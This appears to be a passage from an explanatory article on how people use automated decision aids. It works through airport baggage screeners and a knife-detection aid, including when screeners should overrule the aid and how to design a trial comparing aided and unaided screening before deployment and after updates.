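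Keeping a person in charge achieves little, though, if that person has almost no basis for overruling the aid. When half the bags hold knives, a screener with a d′ of 1 should overrule the 93% aid only about twice in 1,000 bags. Blaming that screener for the aid's misses would be unfair. Where the law allows it, the organisation could leave routine decisions to the aid, while people track its errors and handle appeals and unusual cases.

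### A trial before deployment

To find out which of these arrangements will work with its staff, an organisation has to measure the accuracy of its operators alone, the aid alone, and the operators with the aid, because it can't tell from the maker's accuracy figures. It should measure easy and hard cases separately, since the aid may help more with one than the other and an average wouldn't show this. In the first experiment by Liang and colleagues, where students judged mammograms, recommendations raised the students' accuracy by 2 percentage points on easier images and 13 points on harder ones.

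An airport could start with images from its own scanners, including images of bags that testers have packed with knives. None of these images should have been used to develop the aid. One group of screeners judges the images without the aid, and their results determine which ones count as hard. The airport then runs the aid on every image and measures its hit and false alarm rates separately for the hard images and the rest, which shows whether the aid is also less accurate on the hard ones.

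A different group of screeners practises with the aid and then works one session with it and one without. Half start with the aid. The two sessions use different but equally difficult images, so that nobody recognises a bag from the first session.

Testing at a realistic prevalence takes a lot of screening time. If 1% of bags contained knives, one screener would have to view 10,000 bags to see 100 knives, which would take about 28 hours at 10 seconds per bag. If 50 screeners each viewed 500 bags per session, they would see a total of 250 knives, half of them in hard images. That would be enough to estimate a hit rate of about 85% on hard images to within 6 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if screeners differ a lot. Comparisons between sessions would be even less certain. It would take less time to measure sensitivity with knives in more of the bags and then confirm the results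 by inserting test images into ordinary shifts.

The airport can then use the screeners' unaided sensitivity and the aid's two error rates to calculate the optimum for its own prevalence and the consequences of each type of error. If screeners working alone do worse on the bags that the aid gets wrong, the airport has to lower this estimate.

If aided screeners do better than both unaided screeners and the aid alone, the airport has good reason to let them use the aid. If they do better than unaided screeners but not the aid alone, the airport should try a filter or a fixed rule before blaming the staff. If they come close to the optimum on easy images but not on hard ones, training on hard images is a sensible next step. If the optimum is barely above what unaided screeners achieve, the aid won't improve detection much however well screeners use it.

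The airport should repeat the trial after a few months of normal work and whenever the maker updates the software. An update that makes the aid more accurate may reduce a screener's errors by less than it reduces the aid's. Suppose half the bags hold knives and an update raises the aid's reliability from 93% to 96%. The aid's errors fall from 70 to 40 per 1,000 bags, but the screener with the fixed shift goes only from 72 errors to 62. With an aid that never made a mistake, this screener would still make 50 errors.

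Real operators probably wouldn't waste quite so much of the improvement, because people rely more on better aids. But the shortfall Bartlett and McCarley found with a 96% reliable aid suggests they would still waste much of it. An organisation choosing between a more accurate aid and a better way of using its current one should test both.
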